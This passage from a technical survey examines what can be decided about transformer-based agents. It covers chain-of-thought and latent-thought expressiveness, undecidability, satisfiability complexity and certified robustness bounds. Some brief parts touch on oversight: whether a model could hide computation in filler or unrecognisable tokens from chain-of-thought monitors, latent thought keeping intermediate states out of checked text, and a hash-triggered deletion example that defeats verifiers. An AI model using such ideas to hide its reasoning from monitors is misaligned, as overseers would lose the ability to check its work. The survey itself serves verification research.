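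A chain of thought can also consist of a single repeated filler token, such as a dot. The dots give the model more positions to compute with but record no intermediate results. Under the same assumptions, the number of dots needed to compute parity grows faster than any polynomial in the input's length, so a model can't hide the work for a task like this in a practical number of uninformative tokens. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who monitors chains of thought, although a model could still encode its states in tokens in a way that no reader would recognise.

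### Latent thought

A model can also repeat its computation without writing tokens. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly to all its internal vectors. Another design, Coconut, feeds the final vector back as the next input instead of choosing a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares both designs with chain of thought.

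A problem can be represented as a network of small operations arranged in levels. A chain of thought performs one operation per token, so it needs as many tokens as there are operations. Latent thought can perform all the operations at one level together, so it needs only as many rounds as there are levels. For a list of 64 swaps, a model using latent thought can combine neighbouring pairs to get 32 results, then 16, and so on, finishing in six rounds.

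Their experiment on combining 64 such operations fits this account. A looped transformer reached 100% accuracy with six rounds and 0.8% with four, about the same as guessing among 120 orders. A model with chain of thought reached 100% with 32 tokens and 0.8% with 16, so it could skip every second intermediate result but not three out of four, much as with parity.

Xu and Sato prove that a model with (log n)ᵏ rounds of latent thought can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, which is defined like TC0 but with circuits of depth (log n)ᵏ. With the same number of chain-of-thought tokens, a model can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. The result allows a different model for each input length n, with a width that grows polynomially in n.

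A model that samples the tokens in its chain of thought can run randomised algorithms, such as ones that estimate how many solutions a set of constraints has. Latent thought is deterministic until it outputs a token. Under a standard assumption, it can't match sampled chain of thought on some counting problems, even with polynomially many rounds.

When a model uses latent thought, a verifier is again checking a recurrent policy. The model's state between rounds is a list of numbers, which a looped transformer overwrites, so unrolling and bound propagation apply in principle. But the intermediate states no longer appear in the text, so checking the text can't find errors in them.

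### Universality without training

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves universality for an actual model, Meta's Llama 4. The proof uses a Lag system, a simple rewriting machine. At each step, the machine reads the first two symbols of a string, appends one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. One Lag system with 1,857 rules can simulate every Turing machine.

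Lewandowski and colleagues searched automatically for a system prompt that makes Llama 4 apply these rules. In a test with greedy decoding and fixed random seeds, the model applied all 1,857 correctly. The harness limits the model's context at each step to the prompt and two symbols, so the tested cases are the only ones that can arise. If the model responds the same way each time, this finite test proves that it will apply the rules correctly in runs of any length.

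The same method works for models with random, frozen weights. Instead of using a prompt, Lewandowski and colleagues trained a codebook, which is a pair of small networks. One translates the Lag system's symbols into the model's inputs, and the other translates the model's outputs back into symbols. Both attention models and recurrent networks passed all 1,857 tests if they were above a minimum size that depended on their design.

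Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but isn't the source of its computing power. A printed table of the 1,857 rules would also be universal in the same harness, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The unlimited memory comes from the string outside the model, which the harness reads from the front and extends at the back. In ordinary decoding, by contrast, once the text outgrows the context window, the beginning is no longer part of the model's input.

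### From universality to undecidability

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program and halts exactly if that program does not halt when given its own text. Given its own text, D would then halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

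Universality carries this result over to language models:

1. For every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it with an unlimited chain of thought and writes "done" exactly if the machine halts.
2. A verifier that could decide, for every transformer and prompt, whether the model ever writes "done" would therefore solve the halting problem.
3. So no such verifier exists.

Llama 4 in Lewandowski and colleagues' harness can simulate every Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide for every input string whether the machine it simulates will halt. This undecidability holds even though the model's weights and the prompt are fixed.

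As with recurrent policies, partial methods are still possible. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) points out that programmers have many tools for checking whether a program terminates, although none can work on every program. The argument also has premises that a real agent may not satisfy.

### Does the agent have unlimited memory?

Under greedy decoding, a model with a finite context window is a finite state machine, so on its own it can't simulate every Turing machine.

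An unlimited window would not be enough to change this. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model has fixed floating-point precision and no position information, the text it generates either ends or settles into a cycle in which no token appears twice. The paper notes that a similar argument covers the decoder-only design of current language models. With fixed precision, the model can detect whether certain kinds of token have appeared earlier in its output, but it can't keep an exact count. Later tokens can't undo an earlier appearance, so the set of facts the model can detect about its output never shrinks. Once this finite set stops growing, each token depends only on the one before, so the text must enter a cycle unless it ends.

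The proof leaves out position information, which most deployed models have, but the result still shows that universality needs an additional resource. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision grow, Brösamle and Eckstein use larger models for longer runs, and Lewandowski and colleagues use a string stored outside the model. Of these, only outside storage is available to a deployed agent with fixed weights and precision, so whether the agent is universal depends on its harness and files.

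A real disk is finite too, so every question about a deployed agent is decidable in principle, but answering it can still take too much computation to be practical. For example, Brösamle and Eckstein's summarising models can simulate any machine that fits in their context, so deciding whether such a model ever stops is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### Do the weights matter?

Most of the theorems show that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal, and Brösamle and Eckstein, warn that training may not find them. A developer who wants to verify one trained model doesn't need a method that works for every possible model, and the weights that make the general problem undecidable may be very different from the ones training produces.

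Some trained models learn to carry out such simulations. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers to write the transitions of counter machines for tasks such as recognising prime numbers, on inputs of up to 100 symbols. The models with suitable position information were 100% accurate on numbers in binary, on inputs of up to 300 symbols. Llama 4 followed all 1,857 rules without additional training. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a trained model can't be universal.

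An agent with a shell raises the same difficulty whatever its weights are. It can write and run any program, so a verifier that predicted every tool output would have to predict what arbitrary programs do. As with web pages, the verifier can avoid this by allowing for every possible output.

### What a limit on steps costs

If the harness stops the model after N tokens, every question about its output becomes decidable. For one prompt under greedy decoding, the verifier can run the model and check its output. No general method can be much faster, because a model can simulate t steps of a Turing machine in t tokens. A method that always found the outcome in far fewer than t steps would contradict the time hierarchy theorem, the classical result that machines with more time can solve more problems.

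A proof about an agent also has to cover inputs not yet seen. If a tool returns 50 unknown tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible outputs, so the verifier can't run the model on each. The problem can be hard even for a method that doesn't try every output. Suppose the prompt contains a logical formula, and a web page supplies a true or false value for each of its variables. Some transformer can check the values with a polynomial number of tokens, then write "satisfied" or "not satisfied". To decide whether any page could make it write "satisfied", the verifier has to decide whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

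## Which questions about transformers can be decided, and at what cost

Some questions about transformers are hard to answer even when the transformer makes a single pass, with no chain of thought. The most basic is whether a transformer that accepts or rejects strings of tokens accepts any string. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) call this the satisfiability problem in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. Other researchers call it non-emptiness, because the question is whether the set of accepted strings is non-empty.

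The satisfiability question also applies to language models. For example, we can say that a model accepts a context if the highest-scoring next token is the one that begins a delete command. The question is then whether any context would make the model begin that command under greedy decoding.

### From a safety check to satisfiability

Suppose a transformer reviews an agent's planned tool calls before the harness runs them. A developer wants it to approve a plan only if "confirm" comes directly after every "delete". A verifier can check this in three steps:

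1. It negates the rule, which gives the condition that some "delete" has no "confirm" directly after it.
2. It extends the transformer with an attention head that compares each token with the next one. The extended transformer accepts a plan exactly if the plan breaks the rule and the original transformer approves it.
3. It asks whether the extended transformer accepts any input. If so, that input is a counterexample. If not, the rule holds for every plan.

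Sälzer and colleagues use a similar example, in which a value must follow every key. They treat explanations the same way. To check that a set of warning words always makes a spam filter reject a message, a verifier looks for an accepted message that contains all of them.

Verifying safety properties in general is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, so lower bounds for satisfiability also apply to verification. "The transformer never approves anything" is a safety property, and it is false exactly when the transformer is satisfiable. A verifier that could decide every safety property could therefore also decide satisfiability.

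Sälzer and colleagues study encoders, which answer only once. The difficulty comes from the unlimited number of possible inputs, not from unlimited generation.

### Undecidability from tiles

Their proof uses a tiling problem. An instance consists of a finite set of tile types, a list of pairs that may stand side by side, a list of pairs that may stand one above the other, a starting tile and a final tile. The top row has one tile, the next has two, and so on. The problem is to decide whether some number of rows can be filled so that every adjacent pair is allowed, the top tile is the starting tile, and the last row ends with the final tile.

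Each row can represent one step of a Turing machine, with one tile per tape cell. The machine reaches at most one new cell per step, so the growing rows always have enough room. With suitable tiles, a valid tiling exists if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide the tiling problem.

For any set of tiles, Sälzer and colleagues construct a transformer that reads a proposed tiling row by row and accepts exactly the valid ones. With positions numbered from 0, the first four rows occupy these positions:

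0 | 1 2 | 3 4 5 | 6 7 8 9

To check the tile at position 4, the transformer does the following:

1. It finds the tile's row. If the top row is row 0, row r begins at position 0 + 1 + … + r, and the position information at position r includes this sum. Row 2 begins at position 3 and row 3 at position 6, so position 4 is in row 2.
2. One attention head reads position 5, and the layer checks that the two tiles may stand side by side.
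3. Another head reads the tile below. Row r has r + 1 tiles, so this tile is three positions later, at position 7.

The fourth and last layer combines the results from all positions. The transformer accepts at least one input if and only if a valid tiling exists. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable for any class of transformers that includes these.

The construction uses averaging hard attention, a small ReLU network inside each attention score, and position information that contains both the position and the running sum. The numbers grow only polynomially with the input length n, so on the order of log n bits can store them exactly, and the problem remains undecidable at logarithmic precision.

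### Undecidability with softmax

Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the same holds for softmax attention. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does, even for transformers with two attention layers and no position information. The proof encodes equations instead of tilings.

Without position information, a transformer can't detect the order of the tokens, but it can count them. Suppose it should accept a string exactly if the number x of a's and the number y of b's satisfy x² − 2y² − 1 = 0. The string "aaabb" has five letters and an end marker, so there are six positions. If all of an attention head's scores are equal, softmax gives every position the same weight, so the head computes an average. The averages are 3/6 for the a's, 2/6 for the b's and 1/6 for the marker.

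To square the first fraction, the transformer keeps the value 3/6 at every position with an "a" and replaces it with 0 at every other position. Averaging these values over all positions gives 3/6 × 3/6 = 9/36. The same steps give 4/36 for the b's and 1/36 for the marker. Since 9/36 − 2 × 4/36 − 1/36 = 0, the transformer accepts the string.

Transformers can compute any polynomial in the token counts this way. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide whether an arbitrary transformer of this kind accepts at least one string. Two layers are enough for this result because adding unknowns can turn any polynomial equation into a system of quadratic equations.

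In these transformers every position attends to the whole input, whereas in a language model each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. The result also requires precision that grows with the input.

### Limits on length and precision

A deployed model has a bounded context window and fixed precision, and either limit makes satisfiability decidable. If the input may have at most n tokens, an accepted input is a certificate of satisfiability, because anyone can check it by running the transformer.

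The problem's complexity depends on how its statement expresses the bound n. A bound of a million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary. The search is the same in both cases, but complexity theory measures running time relative to the length of the statement. With a unary bound, the certificate is about as long as the statement, and Sälzer and colleagues prove the problem NP-complete. With a binary bound, the certificate can be exponentially longer than the statement, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

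With fixed precision, satisfiability is decidable even without a limit on input length. Sälzer and colleagues show this for transformers with softmax or averaging hard attention whose position information repeats after a fixed period. A fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so any very long accepted input contains a stretch that can be removed without changing the answer. Repeating this produces an accepted input whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size, so satisfiability is in NEXPTIME.

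If the position information can be arbitrary, the problem is still decidable, because b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ positions. But it is NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time method works for every transformer in this larger class.

### A very long counter in a small transformer

Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers with unique hard attention (one position per head) and no position information. A head can be restricted to earlier positions and can choose the most recent of several equally good matches. This is enough to check a counter. With two bits, one accepted string is

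00a#01b#10c#11b#

At each "#", a head reads the previous "#", and the transformer checks that the number has gone up by one. At each letter, another head reads the previous letter, and the transformer checks that the pair is on a list of permitted neighbours. It also checks that the first number is 00 and the last is 11. With N-bit numbers, the transformer's size grows polynomially with N, but every accepted string contains 2^N numbers. For N = 20, such a string is about 23 million symbols long.

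The next stage uses these numbers as column labels in a grid. With two-bit labels, a row has four cells. If each cell stores one bit, a row stores a four-bit number. These two rows store 5 and 6, with the lowest bit on the left:

001#010#101#110#

000#011#101#110#

The first two digits of each cell are its label and the third is the stored bit. To compare a cell with the one above it, a head looks for the most recent cell with the same label. The transformer can then check that each row stores one more than the row before. (Each cell also needs a carry mark, which these rows leave out.) If the rows must count from the lowest number to the highest, the accepted strings become very long:

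| Bits per label | Cells per row | Rows | Symbols in the shortest accepted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 10,240 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | about 6.3 million |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | about 960 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 | about 10^312 |

In the table, a stored bit and its carry mark count as one symbol. In Bergsträßer and colleagues' full proof, each row is one step of a Turing machine that does the counting, so the strings are even longer.

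If an automaton accepts any string, it accepts one shorter than its number of states, because a longer run visits some state twice and the loop between the visits can be cut out. An automaton equivalent to this transformer therefore needs more states than the shortest accepted string has symbols, so it is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. A recurrent network with B bits of memory has at most 2^B states, so an equivalent network needs exponentially many bits. Every transformer of this kind has an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size.

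The rows can represent the steps of any Turing machine that uses 2^N tape cells. Deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one string is therefore as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE, and Bergsträßer and colleagues prove it EXPSPACE-complete. The same is true of deciding whether two transformers accept the same strings, a question a developer might ask after compressing a model. For deterministic finite automata, both problems take only polynomial time.

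### Why the NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE results are compatible

Satisfiability at fixed precision is in NEXPTIME for the class of transformers studied by Sälzer and colleagues, and EXPSPACE-complete for the class studied by Bergsträßer and colleagues. Because the classes differ, these results are compatible even if EXPSPACE is larger than NEXPTIME, as most researchers believe. The shortest accepted input is at most exponentially long in the first class but can be doubly exponentially long in the second, which is too long for a NEXPTIME certificate.

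Attention accounts for much of the difference. A unique hard attention head can select the most recent matching cell however many earlier cells match. A softmax or averaging head spreads its weight equally over all the best matches, and at fixed precision it can't separate one match from the rest once there are enough of them. Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that if every head attends only to earlier positions and selects the earliest match, non-emptiness drops to NEXPTIME. Such a head can no longer find the row directly above.

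According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), transformers with unique hard attention whose heads always take the leftmost match can't decide which of two symbols is more common, while softmax and averaging attention make counting possible.

Unique hard attention can express everything that fixed-precision softmax attention can, but not vice versa, so the EXPSPACE-hardness proof doesn't automatically apply to deployed language models. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly fixed-precision softmax transformers can represent the strings used in that proof.

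### A state machine too large to write down

A language model with a finite window is a finite state machine with far too many states to list. Merging contexts that lead to the same behaviour may give a small machine, but the succinctness results show that the merged machine can be large even when the model is small.

A window limit weakens the argument from string length. If no accepted string is longer than a million tokens, the argument gives a lower bound of at most about a million states for the automaton. The column labels give a much larger lower bound. Suppose a transformer accepts a string exactly if it consists of two rows of 1,024 labelled cells and both rows store the same bits. Each accepted string has only 24,576 symbols, but an equivalent automaton must be in a different state after each possible first row, because each requires a different second row. It therefore needs at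 least 2^1,024 states, or about 10^308.

A recurrent network could do the same job with little more than 1,024 bits of memory. The number of states therefore rules out methods such as L* that list states explicitly, but not a compact description. A verifier would have to reason about large sets of states at once, for example by using invariants. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest trying symbolic methods from hardware and software verification, which work this way.

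### State-space models

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, ask the same question about models with a state of fixed size. Each layer updates its memory by the rule

hₜ = g(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + u(xₜ)

where x is the input, g sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, and u sets what it adds. In a diagonal model, such as Mamba, g multiplies each number in the memory by its own factor, which can depend on the input.

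Satisfiability is undecidable here too if precision is unlimited or grows logarithmically with the length of the input. This is because the input can encode a run of a two-counter machine, and the model can track the counters by addition and check every step.

Fixed precision helps much more for recurrent models than for transformers. If the memory holds B bits across all layers, then in any input of more than 2^B tokens the model must have the same memory at two different positions. Cutting out the tokens between them doesn't change the answer, so the search can stop at inputs of exponential length. It can guess the input one token at a time, storing only the current memory and a step counter. This puts the problem in PSPACE, and for diagonal models it is PSPACE-complete even with six bits per number.

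| Restriction | Transformers | Diagonal state-space models |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic precision | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens, n in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, n in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed precision, averaging hard attention, any position information | NEXPTIME-hard | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed precision, unique hard attention | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

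(The last two rows differ only for transformers, since diagonal state-space models have no attention.)

The last row shows a proven gap, because PSPACE is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE. A verifier for a state-space model needs only polynomial memory, while one for unique hard attention sometimes needs exponential memory. But a search that uses little memory can still take very long, since a model with 512 bits of memory has up to 2^512 states.

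### Which lower bounds depend on unproved assumptions

The undecidability and size-gap results do not depend on any unproved assumption. Problems that are complete for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE also provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Every algorithm for an EXPSPACE-complete problem provably needs exponential memory in the worst case, but the claim that it needs doubly exponential time rests on a conjecture.

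The NEXPTIME result for bounded inputs is weaker in practice than it sounds. A window length of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write, so time exponential in the number of digits may be only polynomial in the window length. The unary version of the problem, which measures running time against the window length itself, is NP-complete, so a verifier that runs in time polynomial in the window length is impossible only if P differs from NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to soon settle whether P equals NP. The hardness of the PSPACE-complete problems depends on a weaker assumption, that P differs from PSPACE.

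Even if P differs from NP, NP-complete problems might take only slightly more than polynomial time. Researchers get sharper estimates by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

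OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Apart from a polynomial factor, its algorithm takes time

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which a Claude model discovered.

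The completeness results for transformers and state-space models still hold because none of them used the hypothesis. Estimates that a check takes time 2^(cn) are no longer justified if they relied on the hypothesis, although they may still be true. When a prompt contains a 3-SAT formula and a web page supplies the values of its variables, deciding whether any page could satisfy the formula is the 3-SAT problem, so the new algorithm applies directly.

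The 3-SAT result doesn't extend to transformers in general. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A formula describing a transformer's forward pass would likewise need variables for the intermediate values, perhaps billions. If few tokens are unknown, trying every possible combination of them could still be faster than solving the formula.

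The refutation also has no practical effect on solvers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculates that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard method in practical SAT solvers.

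### Do worst cases matter for trained models?

These lower bounds all come from transformers designed to be hard to analyse, and trained models might be much easier. Practical solvers handle many large 3-SAT instances although 3-SAT is NP-complete, and exact verifiers have proved facts about small recurrent policies although verifying recurrent policies is NP-hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs transformers with very large counters, and that the evidence is mixed on whether training produces transformers that encode such counters compactly. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

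*The Counting Power of Transformers* reports some evidence to the contrary. In its experiment, small softmax transformers learned to decide whether the number of b's in a string was at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. They were at least 99% accurate on strings of up to 500 letters and at least 94% accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000. This is weak evidence that they learned to compute high powers, because for k = 5, every string of up to 1,000 letters with at least four a's passes (4⁵ is 1,024). A model only has to treat strings with fewer than four a's separately.

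The same paper cites a more troubling result, a proof that verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable. C-RASP is a simple programming language that researchers designed to describe what transformers learn easily, and its programs compile into softmax transformers. Verification may therefore remain undecidable even when restricted to behaviour that transformers learn easily.

A prompt can also make a language model agent hard to verify. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to delete a directory if a web page contains a password of up to 20 characters with a given SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint that a program can compute quickly but nobody knows how to reverse. The agent can check the hash with a standard tool, so its weights need no unusual structure. To decide whether any page could trigger the deletion, a verifier would have to find such a password or prove that none exists.

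A sound but incomplete verifier can return "unknown" in a case like this, and the lower bounds apply only to verifiers that are both sound and complete. Sälzer and colleagues note that existing methods for verifying transformers are incomplete, so the bounds don't directly limit what those methods can prove about a particular model.

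## Guaranteed bounds on a single transformer pass

A verifier can unroll a recurrent policy because it can bound the outputs of each copy of the network. To unroll a language model agent the same way, it would need to take a set of possible contexts and compute a set guaranteed to contain every next token that one transformer pass could produce. Researchers have computed guaranteed bounds for transformers since 2020, mostly for small text classifiers.

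A transformer first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. A verifier usually checks whether the model's answer stays the same when the embeddings of one or more tokens move by at most ε. It computes a guaranteed lower bound on how much higher the original answer scores than any other. If this bound is positive, the answer can't change. The largest ε for which the method finds a proof is called the certified radius.

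### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

A ReLU network multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights, and each ReLU acts on a single number. In an attention layer, the query and the key both depend on the input, so the model multiplies two uncertain values together.

Suppose q lies between 1 and 2 and k between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts qk between −2 and 2. No narrower range is possible if q and k vary independently, but they often depend on the same words. Let x, between −1 and 1, be a change to one coordinate of an embedding, with

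q = 1.5 + 0.5x

k = −x

Now k is positive only when q is below 1.5, and the product never exceeds 1.

The first verifier for transformers, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, describe, preserves such links by bounding each product between two planes. For these ranges, the planes are

k − q + 1 ≤ qk ≤ q + k − 1

The upper bound holds because (q − 1)(k − 1) is never positive, and the lower bound holds because (q − 1)(k + 1) is never negative. In terms of x, the upper bound is 0.5 − 0.5x and the lower bound is −0.5 − 1.5x, which give the true range of −2 to 1.

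The planes are not always this tight. At q = 2 and k = 0, the upper plane gives 1 although the product is 0. Another valid plane, 2k − q + 2, gives 0 there but is too high at q = 1 and k = 0. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mix the two planes for each product and tune the mixture with the gradient methods used to train networks. Every mixture is a valid bound, so poor tuning can make the result loose but not wrong.

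An attention score is the sum of many products. For each score in an attention head, GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, adds 64 products and divides the sum by 8. If a verifier could only bound each product between −2 and 2, the score could be anywhere from −16 to 16. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a token could receive anywhere from almost none to almost all of the attention.

### Weights that must add up to 1

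Bollig classes softmax as a global activation function because each output depends on every input, whereas a ReLU is local. Suppose 1,000 tokens have equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.001, and every score may be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. One token's weight is largest when its own score rises by 0.5 and all the others fall by 0.5:

e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 999 · e^−0.5) ≈ 0.0027

Every token has this same upper limit, so the limits add up to about 2.7, although the real weights always add up to 1. If half the tokens carry the value 1 and half carry −1, applying the limits separately allows a weighted average as low as −1.17, even though an average of 1s and −1s can't be below −1.

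Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute the exact minimum for given score ranges. They prove that it occurs when each score is at either the top or the bottom of its range. If the tokens are sorted from lowest value to highest, those up to some point take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest. The verifier therefore needs to try only 1,001 combinations for 1,000 tokens, instead of 2^1,000. In the example, the minimum is −0.46.

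No method that uses only the separate score ranges can give a tighter bound than this one. Even so, on synthetic attention problems it certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Part of the decline reflects real fragility, since the best attacks left an average lead of about 0.25 with 4 tokens but only 0.01 with 128.

Further improvement requires tracking how scores move together. For example, if all 1,000 scores rise by 0.5, the weights don't change.

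A verifier can also carry forward the constraint that the weights sum to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest.

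Layer normalisation rescales a vector between layers to a fixed overall size, which provides a similar constraint. On a small two-layer model with the largest input change tested, the two constraints together reduced the width of the output range from 4,481 to 7.6.

### Linear bounds and zonotopes

Shi and colleagues tested classifiers with up to three layers that judge whether a review is positive. They changed one or two words in sentences of at most 32 words. They also simplified layer normalisation by removing its division by the spread of the vector, which made the bounds tighter. These are the average results for restaurant and business reviews when one word's embedding may move in any direction:

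| Layers | Radius from interval bounds | Radius from linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Linear bounds were far better than intervals, but each extra layer still greatly reduced the certified radius, while the model's actual robustness hardly changed. With three layers, the method certified only 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word on one dataset and 29% on another, which contained film reviews. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, then a widely used language model, because they judged it too hard to verify tightly.

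Attention also links every position to every other. Tracking all these links from the output back to the input took 140 to 180 seconds in a test on smaller models. Shi and colleagues reduced this to about 25 seconds, with almost equally tight bounds, by working forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest.

Zonotopes are another way to keep track of shared causes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a centre point plus fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Two quantities that depend on the same x share a direction, so they move together. In the example above, their product is −1.5x − 0.5x², and a zonotope can't represent the x² term. The verifier can replace −0.5x² with an independent term between −0.5 and 0, which gives a range of −2 to 1.5. This is narrower than the interval result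 but still slightly too wide.

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) used zonotopes to certify radii on average 28 times larger than the previous best. It also certified sentences in which every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. The code repository, *DeepT*, includes an example with six layers.

The synonym result is more useful in practice than a radius for one word, because a tester can check one word by running the model with every possible replacement from the vocabulary. Shi and colleagues found the distances in the last column this way. But a 30-word sentence with three choices for each word has about 200 trillion versions. Bonaert and colleagues estimate that, for sequences they certified, checking every version would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer than certification.

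### Exact methods

Mixed-integer programming can't encode softmax exactly. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) therefore studied transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative that can give some tokens a weight of exactly zero. The solver also has to handle quadratic constraints, because attention still multiplies queries by keys. In tests on lane-departure warning, transformers were not necessarily more robust than simpler networks.

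Branch and bound tightens loose bounds by splitting ranges and bounding each part separately. Lin and Hong split the input ranges of ReLUs at zero. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) allows splits at other points, which smooth functions need, and applies the method to LSTMs and image transformers. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with linear bounds and supports transformers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

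Branch-and-bound search is slow even on small models. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's comparison on small attention blocks, it took 268 to 395 seconds per case, while their own method took less than 0.1 seconds. Their method raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8% for a model that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, but only from 0.1% to 1.2% for one that recognises all ten digits.

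### The largest transformers analysed

Liu and colleagues tested their method on classifiers of up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model, allowing one word to change. On six-layer models, their certified radius was up to 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues' method. On one-layer models, the two methods differed little because fewer loose bounds could be improved.

Zhang and colleagues analysed a much larger model, the smallest version of GPT-2, which is a decoder-only language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. They checked whether its most likely next token stays the same when every coordinate of every embedding may change by up to ε. Their method approximates all 12 layers at once by a linear function around the original prompt, then adds an allowance for the error. It compares the leading token directly with its 19 closest rivals and uses a cruder bound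 for the other 50,237 tokens. Of 50 prompts, the method certified 98% at ε = 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002, taking about 22 seconds per prompt.

These certificates are not strict proofs, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the error by sampling changes to the input and doubling the result, and a sample can miss the worst case. Their attacks found no counterexample in 150 tests, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that none exists. The paper also gives a formula for a guaranteed bound on the error, but on a four-layer toy model this bound was between 75 and 2,000 times the estimate. With error bounds that large, few if any of the GPT-2 certificates would probably remain valid.

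The allowed changes are also tiny. The tested ε values of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region contains no text other than the original prompt. A developer could check that prompt by running the model once.

The results for GPT-2's first layer need no sampling. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads there that detect repeated names. With ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues proved that one head's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but they could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. On a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, they certified 41% of attention targets in the second layer, taking about 45 minutes per case.

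*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a more realistic set of inputs, made by replacing earlier words in a sentence with other words. It computes bounds for GPT-2 and other open-weight language models one block (a layer of attention and feed-forward computation) at a time, taking a median of 1.4 minutes per block for each sentence. The bounds on separate blocks must still be combined before they can guarantee anything about the next token.

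Transformers are so hard to verify partly because of attention, not just their size. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a linear-bound analysis on an image network with 13.6 million neurons. In such a network, each neuron in a convolutional layer computes its value from a small window of the previous layer, using fixed weights. An analysis that finishes can still give bounds too loose to prove anything. Attention adds computation and makes the bounds looser.

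Statistical guarantees can cover larger systems. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies the detection of harmful prompts when an attacker changes some tokens or adds a suffix. The method takes a million random samples per prompt, passes them through a language model that cleans up the text, and counts how often the system detects harm. Each guarantee applies to one prompt and holds with 99% confidence. Certifying 50 prompts took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

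### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

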